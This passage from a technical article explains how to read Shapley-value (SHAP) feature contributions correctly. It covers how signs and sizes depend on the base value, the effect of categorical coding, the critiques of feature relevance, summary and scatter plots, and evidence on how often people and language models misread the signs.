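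Kumar and Chandran simulated a million rows for each of several settings and counted how often the signs disagreed.

| Average log-odds | Standard deviations of the two effects | Log-odds and probability | Probability and decision | Log-odds and decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.0% | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 0 | 2 and 1 | 6.5% | 17.5% | 21.6% |
| 0 | 200 and 100 | 21.3% | 0.3% | 21.6% |
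| 1 | 2 and 1 | 10.7% | 16.8% | 23.9% |

When the log-odds vary little, the probability curve is almost straight over their range, so Shapley values for the probability have the same signs as those for the log-odds. When the log-odds vary enormously, nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, so the probability behaves like a yes-or-no decision. The rates come from one simple model, but the middle rows are a reasonable warning for ordinary classifiers.

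Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining the output that people use, such as the probability when a bank estimates defaults, or the decision when it accepts or rejects applications. This is sensible, although contributions to a decision can jump when a tiny change moves a row across the threshold. Letzgus and colleagues prefer to explain a predicted price directly, because many different price functions predict prices above 1,000 for the same rows.

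### Categories that the row doesn't belong to

Recoding a numerical feature usually doesn't change its contribution. In *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) prove that a feature's Shapley value stays the same if the recoding is smooth and reversible and the model still makes the same predictions. In 2026, for instance, a developer could replace the age of the 10-year-old house with its year of construction, 2016. The coefficient would change from −1 to +1, but the contribution would still be +20.

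Categorical features are harder because each one usually becomes several columns. Suppose the house model also includes the district. District A adds nothing to the price, B adds 10 and C subtracts 5, and the three districts contain 50%, 30% and 20% of the background houses. The average district effect is 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 2. District A's effect of 0 is 2 below that average, so the district should contribute −2 for a house in A.

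A linear model usually represents the district with *indicator columns*, which contain 1 for houses in a given district and 0 for all others. It leaves out one district, whose effect becomes part of the intercept. If A is omitted, the coefficients are +10 for B and −5 for C. A house in A has 0 in both columns, so the linear formula gives

contribution of column B = 10 × (0 − 0.3) = −3

contribution of column C = −5 × (0 − 0.2) = +1

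The house gets two contributions for districts it isn't in and none for its own. If B is omitted instead, the coefficients measure differences from B, so they are −10 for A and −15 for C. This changes the contributions without changing the prediction for any house.

| Omitted district | Column A | Column B | Column C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | −3 | +1 | −2 |
| B | −5 | none | +3 | −2 |
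| C | +2.5 | −4.5 | none | −2 |

Being in A contributes −5 or +2.5, depending on which column the developer left out. A reader who sees "B = 0" with a contribution of −3 could also conclude that B lowers prices, although B is the most expensive district. The −3 means this house is outside B and lacks the extra 10 that 30% of the background houses get.

Keeping a column for every category doesn't solve the problem. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical model with one column for "smoker = yes" and another for "smoker = no". Both columns can get credit for a non-smoker's low predicted risk of lung cancer, although they contain the same fact.

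### When zero means a different house

The totals in the table agree because the comparison is with the average of the background data. With an all-zero baseline, even the total depends on the coding. For a house in A, the district contributes 0 to the price if A is the omitted district, because a row of zeros then represents another house in A. The total is −10 if B is omitted and +5 if C is omitted, because the zeros then represent a house in B or C. If the model keeps all three columns, the zeros represent a house in no district.

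Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. With an all-zero baseline, a man's gender contributes 0 if men are coded as 0, and −10 if they are coded as 1. Someone checking the model for discrimination could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same prediction. If the baseline is instead the mean of each feature, the contribution is the same under both codings.

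### When the columns can be added up

Hwang and colleagues add up the contributions of a feature's columns to estimate its total effect. In the marginal version, this is exact if the category doesn't interact with other features, as in the district example. The contributions then add up to the difference between the row's category effect and the average effect, however the model combines the columns. If the category does interact with other features, the sum can be wrong. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls adding up the columns' contributions a common misconception.

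The sum can even have the wrong sign, as a small example shows. The explained house is in district C and has a garden, and the only background house is in district B and has none. A tree predicts 205 for every house in C and 200 for every house in B. In A, it predicts 200 without a garden and 260 with one. Switching the district as a whole gives +5 for the district and 0 for the garden, because a garden doesn't change the prediction in B or C.

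Suppose the model now has columns for B and C but none for A. If the column for B becomes known first, it changes from 1 to 0 while the column for C is still 0. The row then describes a house in A, although neither real house is there. If the garden becomes known next, the prediction rises by 60. This happens in one of the six orders, so the garden gets 60 / 6 = +10. Other orders produce a row with 1 in both columns, which this tree treats as B. The district columns get +12.5 and −17.5, which sum to −5, but the district's correct value is +5.

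To fix this, Amoukou and colleagues recommend making all the columns of a category known together. *Owen values*, a variant of Shapley values, keep a separate number for each column but use only orders in which a category's columns are consecutive. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* proves that the Owen values of a category's columns add up to the category's marginal Shapley value. In the garden example, Owen values give the garden 0 and the district +5.

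How much this matters in practice depends on the model. In an artificial example in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021) found that the summed value for a category changed sign between two codings and often had the opposite sign to the correct value. The effect was milder on census income data, where the choice between summing and grouping changed the ranking of the features in 10% of 5,000 cases. The paper doesn't report how often signs changed in the census data.

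For the conditional version, *Explaining predictive models with mixed features using Shapley values* (2020) uses a method that avoids the problem by handling categories without indicator columns. In the paper's simulations, the fastest method with indicator columns took two to five times as long as this one.

Merging categories changes the model's predictions as well as the coding, because the model can no longer distinguish between the merged categories. If the developer combines districts A and B and refits the model, their shared effect is (0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 10) / 0.8 = 3.75. The average effect is still 2, so a house in A now gets +1.75 for its district instead of −2.

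Hwang and colleagues show that someone could use such merging to hide discrimination. They kept a trained model fixed and changed only the data they gave the explainer. In a model that predicts who has public health insurance, combining White and Black people into one category reduced the importance of race to nearly zero. For 98% of people, the contributions still added up to the outcome the model had originally predicted.

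## What does the size of a contribution tell, and what does a zero mean?

The size of a contribution, like its sign, is meaningful only relative to the base value. It is the part of the gap between the prediction and the base value that the Shapley formula assigns to one feature. Contributions share the units of the model's output, so a reader can compare the contributions of house size and age in the house model. Aas and colleagues note that the sum property also makes contributions comparable across predictions.

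A large contribution doesn't show that the prediction is sensitive to the feature. In a linear model, a feature with a small coefficient can get a contribution further from zero than one with a large coefficient, if its value is far from the mean. In the town, where the mean size is 100 square metres and the mean age is 30 years, an 80-year-old house of 102 square metres gets +4 for size and −50 for age. Yet one more square metre would raise its predicted price by 2, while one more year would lower it by 1.

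When features interact, the size of a contribution is an even weaker guide to how much the prediction would change if the feature changed. In the product models of Kumar and colleagues, features with means of zero share the prediction equally. For the row (10, 0.1), the prediction is 1 and each feature contributes +0.5, but adding 1 to the first feature raises the prediction by 0.1, while adding 1 to the second raises it by 10.

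### Percentages of the gap and of the prediction

For the patient with fever and cough, each symptom contributes 30 of the 60 points above the base value, so "50% each" is a fair summary. Percentages work here because both contributions have the same sign as the gap between the prediction and the base value. For the patient with fever and no cough, the fever contributes +10 and the missing cough −30, so the gap is −20. The missing cough then accounts for 150% of the gap and the fever for −50%.

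The contributions for the house of 90 square metres and 10 years cannot be given as percentages of the gap between the prediction and the base value, because −20 for size and +20 for age add up to zero. If the house were half a square metre larger, size would contribute −19 and the gap would be 1. Age would then account for 2,000% of the gap and size for −1,900%.

Dividing by the sum of the absolute contributions avoids such figures. The house's two contributions then get 50% each, and the second patient's shares are 25% for fever and 75% for cough. But these shares don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, and they depend on how the developer coded the features. A house in district A gets −2 for its district if the district is a single feature, or −3 and +1 if it is coded as two indicator columns. The second coding doubles the district's absolute total from 2 to 4, although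 the model predicts the same prices.

The total gap also says little about the parts. These three houses all have a predicted price equal to the base value of 270:

| House | Contribution of size | Contribution of age |
|---|---|---|
| 100 square metres, 30 years | 0 | 0 |
| 90 square metres, 10 years | −20 | +20 |
| 150 square metres, 130 years | +100 | −100 |

Only the first is average in both respects. Someone who saw just the predictions might think size and age were neutral for all three.

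A contribution isn't a share of the prediction either, so the +20 for age doesn't mean that age makes up 7% of the 270. In the model's formula, an age of 10 years takes 10 off the price. The contribution is +20 because that deduction is 20 smaller than the 30 already deducted in the base value for the average age.

Aas and colleagues mention a convention that treats features as unimportant for a prediction if their contributions are small compared with the base value. Whether a feature counts as important then depends on where the output scale has its zero. Suppose a model predicts temperature, with a base value of 10 °C, and cloud cover contributes +5 degrees. In kelvins, the contribution is still +5 but the base value is about 283, so changing the units would turn cloud cover from important to unimportant.

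### Deleting the column and refitting

If the developer deletes a feature and retrains the model, the prediction can change by a different amount than the feature's contribution. Suppose the house data contain the floor area in both square metres and square feet, and the model uses only the first column. Size contributes −20 for the house of 90 square metres. If the developer deletes the square-metre column, the new model can use square feet instead, and the prediction stays at 270.

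A feature's contribution can even have the opposite sign to the effect of including its column in the model. In the earlier example with standardised features, where the price depends on floor area alone, the prediction is 0.3 and area contributes +0.3 in the marginal version. Without the area column, the best linear model is 0.8 × rooms, which predicts 0.8 for that house because its value for rooms is 1. Including the area column therefore lowers the prediction by 0.5.

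A contribution also doesn't measure how much a feature improves accuracy. A model that has memorised noise in a column can give that column large contributions, yet may predict better without it. According to Kumar and colleagues, Shapley-based methods don't clearly show how including or excluding a feature affects accuracy. The older use of Shapley values in regression came closer to measuring this, because its value function was R², the share of the target's variance that the refitted model explains.

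### Zeros that hide an effect

In the marginal version, a feature that never affects the model's output gets a contribution of exactly zero, as Merrick and Taly prove, but a zero contribution doesn't imply that the feature has no effect on the output.

A house of 100 square metres gets a contribution of 2 × (100 − 100) = 0 for its size, although each further square metre adds 2 to the predicted price. The contribution would also be zero if the coefficient were 200. The zero means that the house is of average size, not that size has no effect on the predicted price.

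Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, give a curved example,

f(x₁, x₂) = cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂)

where both features are spread evenly from −1 to 1. The contribution of x₁ is cos(2πx₁). At x₁ = 0.25 it is zero, exactly where the curve is steepest. At x₁ = 0 it reaches its maximum of 1, and there the slope is zero. Enouen and Liu describe a contribution as a height, in contrast to a slope. To find out whether a feature matters to the model at all, they would check whether its contribution varies across rows.

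A feature's contribution can also be zero because its effects in different orders cancel. This happens in the earlier model x₁ × x₂ for the row (2, −3), when the features are independent and have background means of 1 and 3. When x₁ becomes known first, it raises the average prediction from 3 to 6. When it becomes known second, it lowers the prediction from −3 to −6. The average of +3 and −3 is zero, so x₁ gets zero and x₂ gets the entire gap of −9. Yet raising x₁ from 2 to 3 in this row would lower the prediction by 3.

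### How an interaction gets divided

Conversely, a feature can have a non-zero contribution even if it makes no difference to the score in this row. The patient with a fever and no cough gets +10 for fever, but the score would be 0 with or without the fever. The +10 comes entirely from the order in which fever becomes known first.

Lundberg and colleagues propose *SHAP interaction values* to separate what a feature does alone from what it does in combination. With two features, the interaction is

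v(both known) − v(only fever known) − v(only cough known) + v(neither known)

For the patient with both symptoms, the interaction is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = +20. The method assigns half of this, +10, to each feature. The rest of a feature's contribution is its *main effect*, here 30 − 10 = +20.

| Patient | Main effect of fever | Main effect of cough | Interaction | Contribution of fever | Contribution of cough |
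|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | +20 | +20 | +20 | +30 | +30 |
| Fever, no cough | +20 | −20 | −20 | +10 | −30 |
| Neither | −20 | −20 | +20 | −10 | −10 |

Having a fever has a main effect of +20 whether or not the patient coughs. For the second patient, the interaction of −20 cancels this effect, but the Shapley formula assigns only half of the interaction to fever, which leaves fever with a value of +10. For the patient with neither symptom, the interaction is positive because the two absences together lower the score by 20 instead of 40.

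The equal division follows from the symmetry axiom and does not show which symptom was more responsible. Enouen and Liu state the general rule, which divides an interaction equally among its features, so each feature in a three-way interaction gets a third. Interaction values undo this division only for pairs, and they spread any larger interactions over the pairs and main effects. They also produce far more numbers, since a model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs. But Lundberg and colleagues can compute them for trees by running their algorithm twice per feature, once with the feature present and once with it absent.

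In the conditional version, an interaction may come from the data rather than the model. In the earlier example with f = x₁ and two binary features that are always equal, either feature alone raises the average prediction for the row (1, 1) from 0.5 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, although the model doesn't use x₂. Each feature's contribution is its effect alone plus half the interaction, or 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25. A model that averages two independent binary features gives the same contributions for this row with no interaction.

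Enouen and Liu conclude that contributions can't show whether features work together or duplicate each other. As a practical test, they suggest training a model without interactions on the same data. If that model easily matches the original's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, they consider the contributions generally trustworthy. Matching the predictions is the stricter check, since two equally accurate models can give different predictions for the same row.

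### Features that could not have changed the outcome

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) used examples like the patient with a fever and no cough to make a general case against Shapley values. They relied on a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing them at the row's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is *minimal* if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is *relevant* to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

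For the patient with a fever and no cough, the absence of a cough guarantees a score of 0. That single feature is the only minimal sufficient set, so fever is irrelevant, yet fever gets +10. Huang and Marques-Silva use a similar example, a model that returns x₂ if x₁ is 1 and x₃ if x₁ is 0. For the row (1, 0, 1), the model returns x₂, which is 0, so x₃ has no effect on the output. x₃ still gets +0.125 if all eight combinations of values are equally likely.

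In both cases, the irrelevant feature at least has the smallest contribution. Marques-Silva and Huang's *Explainability is Not a Game* gives a case where the ranking is reversed. A college predicts how many extra-curricular activities each student will take up. The model returns 1 for every honours student. Among the others, it returns 7 for arts students from urban households, 4 for arts students from elsewhere, and 0 for everyone in humanities or sciences. All twelve combinations count equally, so the base value is 17/12, or about 1.42.

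The explained student is an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences. Her prediction is 1, and honours status alone guarantees it. But honours status contributes 0, the urban household +0.08 and sciences −0.5. The steps for honours status show why:

| Already known | Average before | Average after | Step | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.42 | 1 | −0.42 | 1/3 |
| Urban household | 1.67 | 1 | −0.67 | 1/6 |
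| Sciences | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 1/6 |
| Both | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 1/3 |

Honours status lowers the expected number compared with students in general and raises it compared with science students. With these weights, the steps cancel exactly. If the arts students outside the honours programme took up 3 and 2 activities instead of 7 and 4, honours status would get +0.28 and rank first, even though the model's predictions for honours students and science students would be the same.

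Marques-Silva and Huang chose these numbers to produce the zero, but Huang and Marques-Silva's *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misleading cases exist for yes-or-no models with any number of features above a very small minimum. Their *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) tests two published decision trees. In a tree for diagnosing meningitis, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute contribution than a relevant one in 151 of 768 possible rows, or 19.7%. In a textbook tree that separates ripe from unripe fruit, this happened in 82 of 486 rows, or 16.8%. The counts give every possible row the same weight, however rare it would be in practice.

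### The extension to regression

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, extend the argument to regression. Their smallest example is a tree with two binary features that returns 1 whenever x₁ is 1. When x₁ is 0, it returns 1.5 if x₂ is 1 and −0.5 if x₂ is 0. For the row (1, 1), x₁ guarantees the prediction of 1 but contributes 0, while the irrelevant x₂ gets the whole +0.25 difference from the base value. They also construct a continuous function of two numerical features in which the feature that guarantees the prediction again gets zero, so the problem isn't limited to functions with sudden jumps.

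With numerical outputs, relevance usually requires a tolerance, because almost any change in a feature moves the prediction slightly. Létoffé and colleagues treat two outputs as the same if they differ by at most a chosen amount δ. Whether a feature is relevant can depend heavily on δ. Suppose sizes in the town run from 50 to 150 square metres and ages from 10 to 50 years. For the 10-year-old house of 90 square metres, changing the age can lower the price by at most 40. If δ is 50, the size alone is therefore sufficient and age is irrelevant. If δ is 30, both features are relevant, although the contribution of age is +20 in both cases.

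### Two different questions

One reply is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the outcome, whereas Shapley values divide the difference between the prediction and the average among all the features, including those that pushed the prediction the other way. For one patient in the meningitis tree, the absence of petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin) is irrelevant but contributes −0.14, about three times the size of the contribution from either vomiting or the area where the patient lives. Petechiae alone would have guaranteed the predicted class, so their absence made that class less likely, even though the patient ended up in it for other reasons. The absence is irrelevant because a minimal sufficient set cannot include evidence against the outcome.

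The reply also covers the most common kind of zero. Létoffé and colleagues want a feature to get zero if and only if it is irrelevant. Any linear model breaks that rule by giving zero to a relevant feature whose value is average, such as the area of the 100-square-metre house. This zero is not an error.

It is less convincing for the honours student. Asked why her prediction is 1 and not 1.42, most people would answer that the model gives every honours student a 1. Few would say that her field of study was responsible and her honours status wasn't. Interaction values help somewhat, because they split the zero for honours status into a main effect of −0.46, an interaction of +0.52 with the field of study and an interaction of −0.06 with the type of household. Without those numbers, a reader might think that honours status is unimportant.

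Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the reply in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, writing that they can't imagine a meaning for the contributions that would keep such cases from misleading people. They also quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0, and consider it disproved. They disprove it only in the everyday sense of "no influence". The axiom covers only features that never change the value function, and in the college example the field of study does change it.

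Enouen and Liu cite Huang and Marques-Silva among the critics who show that Shapley values must fail in some applications, but complain that many such critiques are piecemeal and miss the common cause. They think the real limitation is that one number per feature can't represent interactions. This fits the college example, where the field of study matters only for students outside the honours programme, and so does their advice to look at more than one row. Honours status contributes about +1.6 for an arts student from an urban household who isn't in the honours programme, but the explained student would still see a zero.

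The critics have moved from rejecting Shapley values to replacing the value function. Létoffé and colleagues set v(S) to 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and to 0 if they aren't, then apply the usual formula. Under this definition, honours status gets 1 and the other two features get 0. For the patient with a fever and no cough, cough gets 1 and fever gets 0. For the patient with both symptoms, each gets 0.5.

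They compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's on ten tabular classification datasets, measuring the overlap between the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. Methods with different value functions can be expected to disagree, and the disagreement doesn't show which ranking is more useful. In regression, the new scores also carry less information than SHAP values. They always add up to 1, have no units and are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the predicted price.

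## Can a feature's overall direction be read from the values of many rows?

A feature's overall direction can often be read from how its contributions change as its value increases. Their signs alone don't show it. In the town, each extra square metre raises the contribution of size by 2 for a house of any size, so size raises the predicted price, even though every house smaller than average gets a negative contribution for it.

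Analysts usually summarise many rows with a bar chart, a summary plot (also called a beeswarm plot) or a scatter plot. The bar chart doesn't show a feature's direction, but the summary plot shows it through colour and the scatter plot shows it through the slope of its points.

### Why averaging signed contributions fails

Averaging a feature's contributions over all rows doesn't reveal its overall direction if the explained rows are also the background data, because the average is then zero. In a linear model, each contribution is the feature's distance from its mean multiplied by a coefficient, and those distances add up to zero.

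The marginal version gives zero for every other model too, even if the features interact or are correlated. Each marginal contribution is an average over comparisons with single background rows. For example, if one house is 80 square metres and 50 years old and another is 120 square metres and 10 years old, explaining the second against the first gives +80 for size and +40 for age. Explaining the first against the second gives −80 and −40. In any model, changing the features back in the opposite order reverses each step, so every change in the prediction is matched by an equal and opposite one. The contributions from each pair of rows therefore cancel.

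A feature's exact conditional Shapley values also average to zero over all rows. Whichever features are already known, the conditional predictions average to the base value, so adding another feature changes the prediction by zero on average.

Correlation matters when software only approximates conditional Shapley values. Without background data, the tree method of Lundberg and colleagues follows both branches at a split on an unknown feature and weights them by their shares of the training rows. Suppose fever and cough usually occur together. The tree still splits on fever first and gives a score of 80 when both symptoms are present and 0 otherwise, so the base value is now 32.

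| Symptoms | Share of patients | Contribution of fever | Contribution of cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40% | +36 | +12 |
| Fever only | 10% | +16 | −48 |
| Cough only | 10% | −36 | +4 |
| Neither | 40% | −16 | −16 |
| Average | | +6 | −6 |

The averages have opposite signs, although both symptoms affect the model's score in the same way and a cough never lowers it. If the tree split on cough first, the two averages would swap.

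A feature's average contribution can also differ from zero because the explained rows differ from the background data. If an analyst explains the houses on the new estate against the town, the average contribution is 2 × (80 − 100) = −40 for size and −1 × (5 − 30) = +25 for age, because the estate's houses are smaller and newer than the town's on average. Both signs are the opposite of the feature's direction, since the model's prediction rises with size and falls with age.

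Counting signs doesn't reliably show a feature's direction either. In the curved model, where price = size² / 50, the contributions of size for the four background houses are −156, −100, −28 and +284. Three of the four are negative, even though the price always rises with size.

### What a bar chart ranks

A bar chart avoids the cancelling by averaging absolute contributions. For the four houses, this gives (156 + 100 + 28 + 284) / 4 = 142. The bar would be the same length if every contribution had the opposite sign, so the chart can't show direction.

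SHAP's bar plot function shows signed contributions when given one row and mean absolute contributions when given many. A reader who has just learned to read the single-row plot may look for signs in the many-row plot, which doesn't show them.

The ranking also favours common effects over rare ones. Suppose a swimming pool adds 300 to the price and 1% of houses have one. A house with a pool gets +297 and every other house gets −3, so the mean absolute contribution is 5.94. A feature that contributes +10 to half the houses and −10 to the rest would rank higher. SHAP's *beeswarm plot* acknowledges this and suggests finding features that matter a great deal to a few people by sorting on the largest absolute contribution, which would put the pool first.

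### Colour in the summary plot

A summary plot has one line per feature, and each line has one dot per row. A dot's horizontal position shows the feature's contribution for that row, and its colour shows the feature's value, from blue for low to red for high. Dots pile up where many rows have similar contributions. A feature's overall direction is visible when the colours run in order along its line. For the town, the line for size would go from blue on the left to red on the right, and the line for age from red to blue. The 10-year-old house, with +20 for age, would be a blue dot on the right of the age line.

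The side of the plot on which each colour lies shows a feature's overall direction. Dots on the right don't by themselves indicate a positive relationship, because every feature that matters has dots on both sides. In its example on incomes, SHAP uses colour and position together, noting that young people (blue) are less likely to earn over $50,000.

Lundberg and colleagues plotted a model of the risk of death for 9,932 people in an American health survey. Age ranked first, and its colour changed smoothly as the risk rose. Blood pressure had a large effect only for a minority with high readings. Many measurements had long tails to the right but not to the left, so the researchers concluded that extreme values can raise the risk a lot but can't lower it much.

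But the side of a tail also depends on which value is rare. A pool adds 300 whether 1% or 99% of houses have one. With pools in 1% of houses, the line has a few dots far to the right. If 99% of houses had pools, those houses would get +3 and the rest −297, so the tail would point left.

*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a clinical guide, warns that the dots of the majority can hide those of rare but important patients, and that the plot can mask interactions. It still considers the plot a good tool for seeing the direction and spread of a feature's effects across patients.

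Enouen and Liu are more critical. A summary plot squeezes each feature's curve onto a single line, and they doubt that colour can preserve what is lost, especially if the curve rises and falls several times. Suppose predicted demand for hire bikes is low at night and peaks twice during the day. Dots for 1 a.m. and 11 p.m. then lie together on the left, one blue and one red, while the peak hours lie on the right in intermediate colours. They also object to using red and blue for feature values, because other SHAP plots use the same colours for positive and negative contributions. They advise looking at the curves themselves, or else dropping the colour.

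For a categorical feature, the order of the colours may mean nothing. According to *sv importance*, part of the code of an R package for SHAP plots, the software turns non-numeric features into numbers before colouring them. If districts A, B and C become 1, 2 and 3, the dots for A and C get the colours at opposite ends of the scale. In the earlier example, the contributions are −2 for A, +8 for B and −7 for C, so the most expensive district has the middle colour.

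### Slope and spread in a scatter plot

A scatter plot shows one feature at a time, with its value on the horizontal axis and its contribution on the vertical axis. In an additive model, the marginal contributions lie exactly on the curve of the feature's own function, shifted to average zero. Raising the feature therefore raises the prediction where the curve rises and lowers it where the curve falls.

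Most real plots show a cloud of points instead of a curve. SHAP's *scatter plot* documentation describes the vertical spread as a sign of interactions, because the same age can have a different impact for different people. Colouring the points by a second feature can show whether that feature is involved in the interaction. Lundberg and colleagues coloured their blood-pressure plot by age and found that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for the young than for the old. After they separated out the interactions, the main effect of blood pressure had very little vertical spread.

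In the conditional version, spread can also come from correlation. In the earlier model that prices houses by floor area alone, the conditional contributions are x₁ − 0.4x₂ for area and 0.4x₂ for the number of rooms. The plot for area has vertical spread even though the model contains no interaction, because houses of the same area have different numbers of rooms. The plot for rooms is a straight rising line, although the model doesn't use rooms. An analyst who didn't know which version the software had computed would misjudge both features.

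Even in the marginal version, the cloud can rise when increasing the feature lowers the prediction in some rows. In the earlier model x₁ × x₂, with means of 1 and 3, the contribution of x₁ is (x₁ − 1) × (x₂ + 3) / 2. This rises with x₁ whenever x₂ is above −3, so it rises in every row if x₂ is spread evenly from −1 to 7. But x₂ is negative in one-eighth of those rows, and there raising x₁ lowers the prediction. For the row (2, −1), raising x₁ to 3 raises its own contribution from +1 to +2 but lowers the contribution of x₂ from −6 to −8. The plot for x₁ doesn't show the drop in x₂'s contribution.

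*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a model of heart disease. In a hypothetical example, a doctor has a 43-year-old patient whose age contributes −0.22. In the plot, contributions rise with age and reach zero at about 53, so the doctor might conclude that the patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53. For one patient in the paper's data, age's contribution rose with age among the 50 most similar patients, but raising only this patient's age lowered the predicted risk. Contributions of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, may also change with age.

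Günther and colleagues propose adding the model's actual behaviour to the plot. For each patient in the neighbourhood, the software varies the age, records how the prediction changes, and draws the largest and smallest changes as two dotted lines. If the lines are close together, the slope of the cloud of points is a fair guide to the predictions nearby. If they are far apart, Günther and colleagues advise against relating the plot to the predictions.

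### One correlation per feature

Some software summarizes the scatter plot with a number or a word. According to R Documentation, *shap.plot.dependence* can add a correlation and a p-value to the plot, and *plot_shap_bar* labels the bars of its importance chart "Negative" or "Positive".

In a linear model, the correlation between a feature's values and its contributions shows the direction of the effect. It is +1 if the coefficient is positive and −1 if it is negative, however small the coefficient is, so the correlation doesn't measure how steep the effect is.

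The correlation between a feature's values and its contributions can mislead when the relationship is curved. If the contribution is x² − 1 and x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the correlation is zero, although the prediction changes steeply on both sides of zero. For the earlier model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)² and the same distribution, the correlation is clearly positive, at about 0.82, even though the prediction falls as x rises for the 16% of people with x above 1.

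According to the documentation for DataRobot, a machine-learning platform, SHAP values inform users "also about the direction of the relationship (positive or negative)". This wording is imprecise. Values from many rows show a direction if the contributions steadily rise or fall as the feature increases. The sign of a single contribution doesn't show it, and neither does DataRobot's Feature Impact score, which averages absolute values and sets the top feature to 100%.

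### Importance and direction in the φ-table

*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting direction separately from importance. The method ranks features by mean absolute contribution, keeps the top few, and fits a linear regression to the model's predictions using only those features, with all variables standardised. The table lists each feature's importance beside its regression coefficient and a 95% confidence interval, and marks the direction as ambiguous if the interval includes zero. The direction therefore comes from the regression, and the Shapley values are used only to select its features.

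They first prove that importance and direction can come apart, using the model

f(x₁, x₂) = a × (x₁² − average of x₁²) + c × x₂

where the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and x₁ is symmetric around zero. The best straight line through the predictions has a slope of zero for x₁, because the rise on one side offsets the fall on the other. Yet x₁ can have any importance, depending on a. With normal distributions, a = 2 and c = 1, the mean absolute contribution is about 1.94 for x₁ and 0.80 for x₂, so the feature without an overall direction comes first.

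A simulation with 100 replications used eight features. Two had linear effects, and the others included a symmetric curve, an interacting pair and pure noise. The rank correlation between importance and the size of the coefficient was only 0.46. About 56% of the top-ranked features had no clear direction, largely because only two of the eight features were built to have one. The regression recovered the sign of every truly linear feature, which is the easiest case for a linear regression, but it also gave a strong direction to 7% of the features that had none.

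For a more realistic test, Kim and colleagues took the features from seven real datasets, generated the target from a known formula, and trained random forests. They then checked whether the signs in the table matched the signs from the same regression fitted to the full sample.

| Dataset | Correct signs, generated target | Ambiguous features, real target | Share of the model's variation explained, real target |
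|---|---|---|---|
| Air Quality | 100% | 19% | 96% |
| Airfoil Self-Noise | 100% | 0% | 64% |
| Bike Sharing | 91% | 36% | 40% |
| California Housing | 75% | 12% | 80% |
| Power Plant | 97% | 0% | 98% |
| Concrete Strength | 100% | 2% | 61% |
| Energy Efficiency | 93% | 12% | 93% |

A sign counts as "correct" here if it matches the sign of a straight-line summary, which may differ from the model's slope in a particular row and doesn't establish a cause. The 75% for California Housing therefore means that a smaller sample often failed to reproduce even the summary's sign. With its generated target, the power-plant data gave 97% correct signs, but the regression explained only 7% of the variation in the model's predictions, so these reproducible signs described very little of what the model does.

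With the real house values in California, average occupancy ranked second in importance. Its coefficient was −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.07, so the table rightly gives no direction for it. Unlike the table, a scatter plot could show whether the effect bends, reverses or depends on other features.

A feature may also be labeled ambiguous only because there were too few rows. For the airfoil data, 16% of the features were ambiguous when the regression used 100 rows, but only 1% were when it used 300. The number of features also matters. In a separate test on the bike data, none of the top three features was ambiguous, but 26% of the top five were.

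Correlated features make the coefficients unstable even if the regression fits perfectly. For the model x₁ + x₂, Kim and colleagues show that certain small errors in the estimated relation between features and predictions grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation. A correlation of 0.95 multiplies these errors by 20, which can be enough to flip a sign.

A linear summary can miss interactions between features. In the bike data, Enouen and Liu found a strong interaction between the hour and whether it is a working day, because people keep different schedules at weekends. An additive model, which fits a separate curve for each feature, left 17.4% of the variation in demand unexplained, compared with 6.6% for a neural network and 6.2% for a model with a few interactions. Straight lines would miss more than the curves did. When a single regression is too coarse, Kim and colleagues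 suggest adding curved or interaction terms, or making separate tables for subgroups, which for the bike data could mean one for working days and one for weekends.

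## How often do people and language models misread the signs?

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models turn contributions into prose. The share of signs they got wrong ranged from 1% to 29%, depending on the model. There is less evidence about people, because most user studies haven't measured whether readers get the sign right.

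### What the user studies measured

Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to split 60 points of risk between fever and cough. The study measured their intuition about sharing credit. It couldn't reveal whether people misread the signs of Shapley values, because the participants produced the numbers themselves and never saw a Shapley value. They were also given the base value, and both symptoms raised the risk, so a negative contribution never came up.

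Kaur and colleagues (2020) came closer to everyday use by observing and surveying data scientists who worked with interpretability tools, including the SHAP package. Many participants misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents, yet used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Data scientists can therefore misunderstand SHAP as laypeople do, although not all the errors this could cause concern signs. Weerts and colleagues (2019) found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. This is less surprising given that the base value and contributions add up to the model's prediction whether or not it is correct.

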